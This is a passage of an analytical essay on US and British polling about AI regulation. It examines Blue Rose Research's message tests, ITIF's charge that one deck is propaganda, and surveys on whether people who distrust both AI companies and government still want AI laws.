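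Outsiders cannot check much of this. Eschaton's *The Message Factory* (2025), a blog post that quotes a press report on the firm, says Blue Rose does not share its methodology and that critics question who joins its web panels. Blue Rose Research's *Blue Rose Message Testing Library* says the firm opens its archive of more than 2,000 talking points only to approved applicants, to keep it "within the progressive ecosystem".

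The lack of detail matters because the effects are small. The gas-price test tested 21 messages on 5,474 people. If each person had seen only one, about 260 people would have seen each message, and the margin of error on a simple comparison between two groups of that size would be 1.96 × √(0.5 / 260), or 8.6 points. The AI messages in the data-centre deck had effects between 0.4 and 1.9 points.

The firm must therefore rely on more than a plain comparison. It says it uses machine learning and Bayesian methods, which can combine new results with earlier information. Adjusting for party and past behaviour, which make most people's votes easy to predict, also removes much of the noise. A plain comparison would need about 11,400 people in each group to tell an effect of 1.9 points from one of 0.6. If the firm could already predict 90% of the variation in people's answers, it would need about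 1,100 in each group. The data-centre deck gives neither a sample size nor a margin of error for its AI messages, so the exact order of the scores is uncertain.

### Which AI messages did best

The data-centre deck lists seven messages meant for candidates for governor, with their scores. The slides label the effect only "support", which in this kind of test almost certainly means support for the Democrat.

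| What the message promises | Whom it blames | Effect (points) | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, will make decisions about healthcare, job applications and legal rights | Corporations that hide behind algorithms | +1.9 | 95th |
| Safeguards and labels against AI scams and deepfakes | "Bad actors" | +1.7 | 92nd |
| Consent and payment for artists and writers | AI systems that copy their work, and those who exploit it for corporate profit | +1.3 | 69th |
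| Age checks, time limits and no companion bots for children | Nobody directly, though AI companies get new duties | +1.3 | 68th |
| Guardrails on data centres that raise bills and pollute the air | Trump, his billionaire donors and big corporations | +0.6 | 30th |
| Opposition to data centres that shift costs onto communities | Big Tech | +0.6 | 28th |
| AI to improve warnings of extreme weather | Nobody | +0.4 | 20th |

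In these results, a message could blame companies and still do well, but opening with that blame didn't guarantee success. The winning message criticises corporations in a clause about algorithms near the end, and the one about artists also criticises them. The two messages that open with an attack on Big Tech or its billionaires did badly, while the one about fraud came second without accusing any company.

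Both of the weak attacks are also about data centres, and none of the four strongest messages is, so the results can't separate the effect of the villain from the effect of the subject. Perhaps voters don't think a governor should stop data centres, or perhaps they dislike hearing about Trump in a message about electricity. Only a test of the same message with and without the attack would show whether the villain was the problem.

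Blue Rose Research offers a different explanation, that weaker messages dwell on abstract ideas such as fairness and corruption. That doesn't fit the first data-centre message well, since it is about utility bills and dirty air. In the same deck, rising utility costs were people's biggest concern about data centres, winning 64% of random one-on-one match-ups. The topic seems concrete enough, so the problem may be the writing. The message compares the centres' electricity use with that of New York City and San Diego combined, then moves on to the president, his donors and the big corporations. Eschaton made a similar objection to an earlier Blue Rose memo, arguing that a low score may mean voters dislike a clumsy statement, not that they don't care about its subject.

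The percentiles also make the differences sound larger than they are. A message at the 95th percentile gains 1.3 percentage points more than one at the 30th, or 13 extra supporters among 1,000 people who have just read it. That could decide a close election if it lasted until polling day, but it is weak evidence of what people think about AI companies.

### The best video in the other deck

The affordability deck's claim about populism is based on different evidence. The firm combined experiments, run between January 2025 and March 2026, that tested more than 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos. It found that "AI-Specific Populism" increased support for Democrats more than other topics did.

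A video about AI jobs might outperform one about abortion or tariffs because AI is new to voters, whether or not the video blames anyone. The finding compares topics, so it provides little evidence on whether blaming companies works better than warning about the technology. It also doesn't contradict the weak scores for attacks on Big Tech, because a fifteen-month collection of videos and a set of written statements for governors are different tests.

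The deck's example of such a video does more than blame companies. It opens with the claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then accuses "mega-corporations" of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. It promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, protected income of up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires. It also claims that politicians on the other side "work for the bots". If the video did well, the reason could be the attack on corporations, the fear of losing a job or the promise of up to $250,000.

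Even if a video isolated the effect of the villain, the firm's score would measure only how it changed votes. Suppose a script persuades 20 undecided voters in every 1,000 to back the Democrat because he sounds as if he is on their side. It scores 2 points, although none of them has become more worried about AI or more willing to support a law. A second script persuades 50 Republicans that unsafe models should need a licence, but they still vote Republican, so it scores zero. The second script would be much more useful to someone trying to pass an AI law with votes from both parties, yet the firm would rank it near the bottom.

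A high score could even be a warning for that campaigner, if the message helps Democrats by making AI regulation sound like their cause.

### The charge of propaganda

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked the affordability deck in *Polling as Propaganda* on 19 March 2026. ITIF called the deck "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat" and said it was a Democratic messaging document that only looks like opinion research.

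ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those who gave it more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. A proposal in the survey would limit the profits of these companies, among others, so ITIF has an interest of its own in the dispute. This doesn't make its criticisms wrong, and readers can check most of them against the deck.

The general charge is partly right, because the deck's last finding is about what increases support for Democrats, and the firm openly works for that party. That partisan purpose is a reason to examine the wording and the firm's conclusions closely, but it doesn't change what 6,594 people answered in March when asked about profits. Gizmodo reported the survey answers without mentioning the test of Democratic videos, and said that Americans recognise AI as a "wealth inequality machine", although the deck has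 no question about whether AI increases inequality.

ITIF has a good case about the wording. The question about workers and innovation pairs helping workers with possible limits on tech companies' profits, and encouraging innovation with ordinary Americans losing their jobs. Most respondents don't own a tech company, so the first downside is much easier to accept. An option that helped workers "even if that means slower economic growth" would have been harder to choose, and the 58% to 20% result would probably have been closer.

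But ITIF's own account of the question is selective. It leaves out the part of the second option saying that innovation would let America outcompete the rest of the world, which is the best reason to choose that option. ITIF also goes too far in saying that the answers show nothing about what people want. Change Research asked voters about stricter rules with a real drawback, that they could mean ceding the lead to China, and a majority still wanted the rules.

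ITIF also accuses the firm of priming, which means influencing answers by what people read beforehand, but the charge is weak. It objects to the firm's description of an economy "already rigged for the elite" that uses technology to "further stack the deck". That description comes from the firm's commentary on its slides, and the deck doesn't present it as text respondents read. The 64% came from a question that offered a reasonably attractive alternative, that hard work pays, and the firm asked it three months before the questions about AI profits. However, the deck doesn't show the order of questions within each survey.

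The think tank has a stronger case when it says the firm conflates two different worries. The firm's deck states that voters see the cost of living and AI as "one unified threat", but it relies on December's answers about prices and later answers about AI, from different samples. People may not connect the two, even though 61% find life less affordable and 55% would limit AI profits. The data-centre deck has slightly better evidence, because its respondents expected AI to worsen the cost of living by a net 17 points. They were far more negative about its effect on the number of jobs in the country, at 49 points.

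ITIF is less fair about the choice of numbers. It says the deck buries the finding that 44% are optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, and leads with the 69% who think an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both findings are on the same slide, halfway through the deck, under a heading that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF doesn't mention another question on that slide, which asked about AI's long-term impact on society and offered "not sure" as an answer. On that question, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

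The other deck contained a stronger example for ITIF. In its key takeaways, the firm states that nearly seven in ten people believe "AI's rise" will be mostly harmful, but the question was about what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, which is a narrower and more alarming scenario.

The criticism of the video script also holds. The script says AI "is projected" to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, but neither the script nor the deck gives a source. ITIF calls this optimising disinformation. Whatever the intention, a test that selects the video that wins the most votes will favour a frightening number whether or not it is true. A safety campaign that copied the script would risk its credibility on a forecast it couldn't defend. This problem doesn't affect the survey percentages, which came from separate questions.

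### Oil companies and the shortage of housing

The firm has also tested messages blaming companies for problems unrelated to AI. In May 2026 it tested 19 Democratic messages about petrol prices, which had risen during a war with Iran. The best, at the 91st percentile, described families spending hundreds of dollars more each month and blamed Trump's war. A message that oil companies were making record profits, with a promise to tax them and give drivers a rebate, reached the 77th. Senator Ruben Gallego's complaint that BP's profits had doubled reached the 58th.

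Attacking oil companies thus worked better than the average message but not as well as describing the household bill. Nearly all of the messages also blamed Trump or his party, as expected when the aim is to help Democrats. The one Republican in the test who blamed the companies, Representative Tim Burchett, said they were "just gouging us". His message scored at the 23rd percentile on the separate scale for moving people towards Republicans. He was also defending Trump over prices at the time, so the attack on the companies may not explain the low score.

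A second test measured more directly whether populism helps. Inclusive Abundance, an advocacy group, commissioned it to settle an argument between Democrats who want to attack corporate power and greedy billionaires and those who prefer "abundance", the idea that government should lower costs by making it easier to build housing, energy and other necessities. From 11 to 17 March 2026, Blue Rose interviewed 3,007 people in 50 of the most competitive congressional districts, then used a statistical model to estimate the results for likely voters nationally. The outcome measured was again a vote, this time for the House of Representatives.

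Inclusive Abundance's *Democrats Don't Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance* (2026) reports that abundance messages can do as well as populist ones, and that adding some populism can make them more effective. Seven of its ten messages about costs reached at least the 90th percentile of everything the firm had tested. The top message, at the 96th percentile, blamed high prices on a failure to build enough homes, energy and child care, and added that "what little gets built goes to the wealthy first". As in the AI message about human oversight, only a few words express resentment, and the main argument is about something else.

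The group was hoping for a result like this, since it wants Democrats of every kind to adopt its ideas. It also doesn't say whether the versions with and without populism were otherwise identical, so the improvement could have come from some other change.

Inclusive Abundance also says Blue Rose has found across its work that the most effective messages name a villain, such as a corporation, an industry or Trump. When the firm asked voters whom they blame for rising costs, they selected wealthy elites and billionaires 59% of the time and big corporations 58% of the time. Both trailed "politicians who'd rather fight than fix problems" by about ten points, and the gap was wider among swing voters.

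That comparison was unfair to the politicians, because their description contains an accusation and "big corporations" does not. Corporations "that raise prices to increase their profits" might have done as well as the politicians. But the politicians' lead is awkward for anyone who blames AI companies to win support for a law, because politicians would have to write that law.

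## When people distrust both the companies and the government

More American voters now see Big Tech than big government as the greater threat to the country's future. In June 2026, 52% chose Big Tech and 47% chose big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, 35% chose the technology companies and 58% chose the government. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of president cannot explain the shift.

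The poll covered 1,002 registered voters. The margin of error on the 5-point lead is about 6 points, so voters may be evenly divided. But the 17-point rise in the share choosing Big Tech is much too large to be due to chance.

Republicans and independents were split. Very conservative voters still saw big government as the greater threat, by 11 points, and so did mothers, by 8. Fox calls these groups exceptions to the swing but gives no 2019 figures for them, so big government's lead among them may have shrunk since then. The leads are also uncertain. If the poll included 200 very conservative voters, the margin of error on the 11-point lead would be about 14 points.

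Chris Anderson, the Democrat who helps run the poll, thinks concerns about government overreach "are shifting toward tech companies". The question cannot show that, because respondents only choose which threat is greater. Somebody who fears the government as much as ever would still change their answer if they came to fear Big Tech more than the government. Campaigners who want new laws should be careful with this result, since a voter who picks Big Tech may still dislike giving officials more power.

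It is also unclear whether people fear the technology itself more than they used to. In the same poll, 79% felt that they controlled technology rather than being controlled by it, the same share as nearly 30 years ago. When asked to describe AI in their own words, 10% said they were afraid of it or that it was dangerous, down from 16% in 2023. But in Fox's December 2025 poll, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

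### Who should regulate AI?

Fox also asked voters in its December poll who should oversee AI. Balara described them as divided, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The three government answers together drew 61%, more than twice the industry's share, so voters disagreed mostly about which part of government should oversee AI.

In a May 2026 Fox poll that asked about each group separately, 54% of respondents wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government, and 39% of state governments (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). People can want companies to take responsibility without trusting them. Someone who thinks a chemical company should keep its river clean may also want an inspector to test the water. In the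 same poll, 80% thought regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

The level of government people prefer depends on the options they are given. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a February and March survey of 1,330 US adults, 52% said the federal government should take the lead and 15% said the states should. Among Republicans, the split was 47% to 15%. A third of adults were not sure. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a July survey of 1,000 registered voters for Third Way, a centre-left think tank. In that survey, 30% thought the federal government was best suited to regulate AI and other technology, 21% chose state and local governments, and only 5% said AI needed no regulation.

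### Britain wants laws from a government it does not trust

In the UK AI Compass, 85% of British adults chose strong AI laws over trusting companies. Stone also asked them how much they trusted the UK government to be able to control AI. Eighty percent did not trust it, including 48% who did not trust it at all, and 18% had any trust. At least 65% of adults must therefore have wanted the laws and distrusted the government, even if everyone who did not choose the laws also distrusted it.

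People can want laws that control companies and still distrust the government, just as a patient can want hospitals inspected and still think the inspectors are useless. The wording of the statements also made it easy to hold both views, because the one in favour of laws was about forcing companies to act and didn't mention the government. Only the opposing statement mentioned it, saying that government should not stand in the way.

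The table shows the two answers for each of Stone's attitude groups. The last two columns give net favourability.

| Group | Want strong laws | Trust government to control AI | Independent regulators (net) | AI Security Institute (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 96% | 3% | +13 | −33 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 94% | 10% | +44 | −2 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 90% | 10% | +21 | −23 |
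| Hopeful Regulators | 74% | 38% | +34 | +18 |
| Uncertain Middle | 73% | 17% | +7 | −22 |
| Market Optimists | 69% | 41% | +37 | +27 |

The three groups most in favour of strong laws are also the three that trust the government least. The same pattern appears between ethnic groups. Black, Asian and other ethnic minority respondents were about twice as likely as White British respondents to trust the government on AI (31% against 16%), but slightly less likely to want strong regulation (79% against 86%).

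People who are very worried about AI probably want more laws and also doubt that anybody in power has the problem under control, so this pattern does not mean that distrusting the government makes people want laws. Stone also used worry and trust to form the groups, so some of the pattern comes from the grouping itself.

The 80% may also partly reflect dislike of the government at the time. Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, had a net favourability of −50 in the same survey, and Labour's support had fallen from 33% of the sample to 14%. Stone argues that people distrust the government more on AI than in general, but his 59% figure for general distrust comes from another organisation's survey. To support that comparison, he would need to ask the same people both questions.

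### The California AI Compass

Stone had found a similar combination in California a few months earlier. TechEquity, a Californian advocacy group, commissioned the study, *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), from Stone's organisation and two American firms, Lake Research Partners and Voss Strategy. They surveyed 1,400 adults online between 29 April and 8 May 2025, then held two online focus groups in July with 21 people in total.

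The survey sampled 1,000 Californian adults, plus extra groups of 100 Black adults, 100 Asian American and Pacific Islander adults and 200 "tech-savvy" adults. The "tech-savvy" label is misleading because the criteria reflect political engagement more than technical knowledge. To qualify, people had to be registered voters who followed the news, took part in politics, used several online platforms and often posted political or social opinions. The researchers weighted this group down to 12% of the final sample. They report a margin of error of ±3.1 points.

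Californians were less pessimistic than the British: 55% were more concerned than excited about future advances in AI, 33% were more excited, and 48% thought AI was advancing too fast. But 59% were concerned that only the wealthiest households and corporations would benefit, and 70% wanted strong laws because they thought voluntary rules did not go far enough.

Most Californians did not trust either level of government to control AI. While 35% trusted the state government, 59% did not, a net score of −24. For the federal government, the figures were 32% and 64%, which TechEquity gives as a net score of −33. At least 34% of Californians must therefore have both wanted strong laws and distrusted the federal government on AI.

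TechEquity calls the state's advantage a small edge. Stone (2025), in *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*, makes it sound much bigger, writing that people saw the state government, "far more than Washington", as able to deliver enforceable laws. In the published figures, trust in the state is 3 points higher than trust in Washington, and distrust is 5 points lower. The small gap is weak evidence that distrust isn't just a reaction to whichever party is in office. Democrats ran the state and Republicans ran Washington, but opposite reactions from Democratic and Republican respondents may have cancelled out.

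TechEquity says people distrust the government because they think the technology industry has too much influence over legislators. In its focus groups, one participant wanted to stop AI companies lobbying politicians, and others asked whether the companies funded lawmakers' campaigns or described lawmakers as "completely captured by industry". But TechEquity's evidence for this explanation comes from these focus groups, and it reports no survey question about why people distrusted the government.

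TechEquity had a reason to emphasise the explanation. It begins its report by accusing the California Privacy Protection Agency of weakening rules on automated decisions under industry pressure. The accusation may be fair, but most Californians had probably never heard of the agency's vote.

Distrust of government can also lead to opposite views on regulation. Stone describes California's Market Optimists, 14% of adults, as sceptical of government oversight because it might hold back innovation. His Alarmed Populists, 19%, felt powerless against unaccountable elites and wanted somebody to rein those elites in. A campaigner who attacks the government's record on AI could please both groups but persuade only the Alarmed Populists to support a new law.

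### Do people want an independent regulator?

People who distrust ministers may want a body that ministers do not run. In Britain, independent regulators had the best net favourability of any institution Stone tested, at +26, ahead of the police at +19. Local government scored −21, nearly as low as AI companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the people Americans most trust to regulate AI are independent experts outside both government and the industry. In the same survey, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% less.

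But "independent regulators" is a flattering description, and people could judge it without thinking of a real regulator. When Stone asked about the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but has no legal powers, 19% were favourable, 27% were unfavourable and 54% had no opinion, for a net score of −8. Stone attributes the low score to obscurity rather than hostility. Obscurity explains the 54%, but not why more of the others were unfavourable than favourable. They may have been guessing from the name, or they may have seen the institute as part of a government they already disliked.

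The wish for an independent regulator does not seem to explain the demand for laws in every group. It could explain it among the Pragmatic Sceptics, who are keen on laws and view independent regulators favourably (+44). But nearly all the Alarmed Populists want strong laws, and their view of regulators is only slightly favourable (+13). The Market Optimists like regulators more (+37), though they are the least keen on laws.

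In the same survey, 78% thought the government itself should be able to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems. The alternative was to trust companies, so the question does not show how many would have preferred an independent body. Asking half the sample about powers for ministers and half about the same powers for an independent regulator would show how much independence matters to people.

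MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies in which 74% of US voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, *Common Ground 2026* (2026) also found that large majorities of Democrats and Republicans favour a federal agency for AI.

A bipartisan agency is different from an independent one. It might reassure people because each party could monitor the other, but Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, as Fortune reported in October. The 74% support is also not evidence that the word "bipartisan" made a difference, because voters might have supported a plain "federal agency" just as strongly.

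An independent regulator might not satisfy everyone who worries about the industry's influence. One Californian participant feared that big corporations and their lobbyists would "control whatever commission we set up".

### Do people think the industry controls the government?

Stone thinks the main reason for British distrust is regulatory capture, which means that a regulator or government serves the industry it is supposed to control. He says people believe the government is competent enough to regulate AI but fear that political leaders are too close to the companies.

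His evidence again comes mostly from focus groups. Rory, who works in the NHS, thought Labour's position on AI had been "written by the tech industry that they're regulating". Nita, a civil servant, complained that people from the leading AI laboratories filled the government's advisory bodies. These opinions are informed, but they came from sessions of professionals who follow policy. A shop worker in a marginal seat may distrust the government for another reason.

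The wording of the survey question doesn't fit Stone's account well. The question was whether people trusted the government "to be able to control AI", which sounds like a question about ability. Someone who thought ministers were honest but incompetent with technology would have answered no. Stone himself writes later in the report that people in low-trust areas see the state as too captured, too inept or too distant.

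Better evidence comes from a September 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Stone reports that 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public interest. The question is directly about capture, and the result shows that the worry is widespread. But it is easier to agree that you are concerned something might happen than that you believe it has happened, and the result does not show that this concern is why people distrust the government on AI.

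Belief in capture is common in the United States too, as Navigator found when it asked about influence in Washington and Verasight found when it asked about industry-drafted rules. Support for regulation is also strong there, which means that many people who think the companies have too much influence still support it.

### Do people back rules but doubt they will work?

The simplest explanation is that people like the idea of AI laws but expect the government to handle them badly. This fits the wording of Stone's trust question better than capture does, and it fits some of what his participants said. Nisha, a data analyst in the NHS, worried that "the people who sign the contracts don't always understand the technology". Some of the American liberals in Engagious' focus groups also expected the government to enforce rules incompetently.

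Surveys that ask whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI don't show why people think it isn't. In June and July 2026, 68% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. They could have said "too little" because they think officials serve the companies, act too slowly, or don't understand AI.

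People who doubt that the government can regulate AI might be less keen to see it try. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of link in a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The researchers measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of advanced AI, and estimated how this support varied with trust in government, in AI companies and in AI itself.

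Among people with similar trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted government more were more supportive of both policies. One standard deviation (a unit based on how much people's answers vary) more trust in government went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down and 0.20 more for bans. The same difference in trust in companies went with 0.27 less support for slowing AI down and 0.11 less for bans.

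The measure of trust in government combined three questions, two of which asked whether governments had the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, its link with support for each policy fell to 0.09. Believing that the government can regulate AI therefore seems to matter more than trusting it in general. This is some evidence that doubts about whether the government can deliver regulation reduce support for it.

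These results seem to conflict with the British ones, where the least trusting groups were the most in favour of laws. The unadjusted correlations in the American data suggest why. People who trusted the government more were less likely to support slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28). They usually trusted AI companies (0.68) and AI itself (0.62) too, so they saw less need for action. The positive link with trust in government appears only when the analysis compares people with the same level of trust in companies and AI, and Stone's figures are not adjusted in this way.

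Perceived risk from AI predicted support for slowing AI down and for bans much better than any kind of trust did. One standard deviation more perceived risk went with 0.49 more support for slowing AI down and 0.59 more for bans. Once the researchers controlled for perceived risk, trust in companies no longer predicted views on bans, and its link with support for slowing AI down fell by about half. Distrust of companies may matter partly because it makes AI seem more dangerous, but Bullock and colleagues say they could not test cause and effect. Their data are also from 2023, before most of the public argument about AI companies.

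### Does blaming companies make regulation look better or pointless?

Criticizing the companies could help persuade people who are wary of government by making regulation look like the lesser evil. A conservative who dislikes bureaucrats may accept government inspections if the alternative is letting a few billionaires do as they please. The conservatives in Engagious' research accepted specific rules despite their distrust of bureaucracy, and voters polled by the AI Policy Institute clearly preferred government-led standards to company-led ones.

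A national survey from the University of Southern California gives this idea some indirect support. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a poll of 2,980 Americans, conducted in October 2026 for a podcast from the university's climate journalism centre. In the poll, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Overall, 78% said it was doing too little to regulate data centres.

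The survey also asked whom people trusted to act in society's best interest on data centres. Big technology companies were not trusted at all by 71%, and the national government by 59%, so at least 30% had no trust in either. At least 37% had no trust in the government on data centres but thought it should be doing more to regulate them. Republicans were slightly less negative than other Americans about both the companies and the government, but most still did not trust the companies at all.

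Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of Big Tech a "key predictor" of wanting regulation, but they publish no figure for the link. High percentages on the two questions do not show that the answers are related. If they were unrelated, about 55% of people would still both distrust Big Tech and want regulation (71% of 78%). Even a strong link would not show that a message attacking the companies creates new supporters of regulation. The trust question was also about data centres, so people may have been thinking of their water supply or electricity bill.

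The opposite danger is that blaming the companies can make regulation seem futile. If AI companies have bought the politicians, a listener may reasonably wonder why those politicians would pass a strong law. Chioma, a policy researcher in one of Stone's focus groups, saw this problem but said that giving up on rules "would be surrender". She argued that only government can make rules, so people have to demand that it become capable of making them.

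Stone thinks that worried people who believe the system can still be repaired move towards the Greens and want tougher rules, while those who have lost trust in it move towards Reform. But his own groups do not fit this theory well. He describes the Pragmatic Sceptics, who lean Green, as having moderate trust and the Disengaged Traditionalists, who lean Reform, as having low trust, yet 10% of each group trust the government to control AI. More of the Traditionalists do not trust it at all (54% to 46%), but that gap is within its margin of error of about 9 points. The Alarmed Populists have the least trust, yet slightly more of them would vote Green than Reform.

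He also finds that Reform gained more in regions with greater distrust of the government. Those regions differ in many other ways, including age, income and views on immigration, so the regional figures cannot show that distrust turned worry about AI into Reform votes.

The Alarmed Populists are the best evidence that distrust does not make people abandon regulation, since 96% of them want strong laws although only 3% trust the government. But choosing strong laws in a survey takes almost no effort. People who feel that action is futile would be more likely to show it when a campaigner asks them to do something, such as write to a politician or change their vote. Many Alarmed Populists do sign petitions, though these may be about other issues.

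Surveys therefore show that some people both distrust the government and support AI laws, but either effect of a message blaming the companies is only inferred. The closest thing to a test is Stone's set of repeated policy questions, which had no control group. After respondents saw information about AI companies, the lead for government oversight and the opposition to a government digital ID both grew, so respondents may have become warier of both companies and the state.

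Stone advises campaigners in low-trust areas to promise to make the companies comply and to give people recourse when they don't, rather than promise that the government will regulate AI responsibly. To test this, researchers could show one group an attack on the companies, a second group the same attack with a claim that the companies have captured the government, and a third group both plus a plan for a regulator that cannot take the industry's money. A control group would read about something else. Everyone would then say whether they supported a new AI law and expected it to work, and would get the chance to email their representative. If the claim about capture raised support for the law but reduced the number of emails, the message would still look successful in an ordinary opinion poll.
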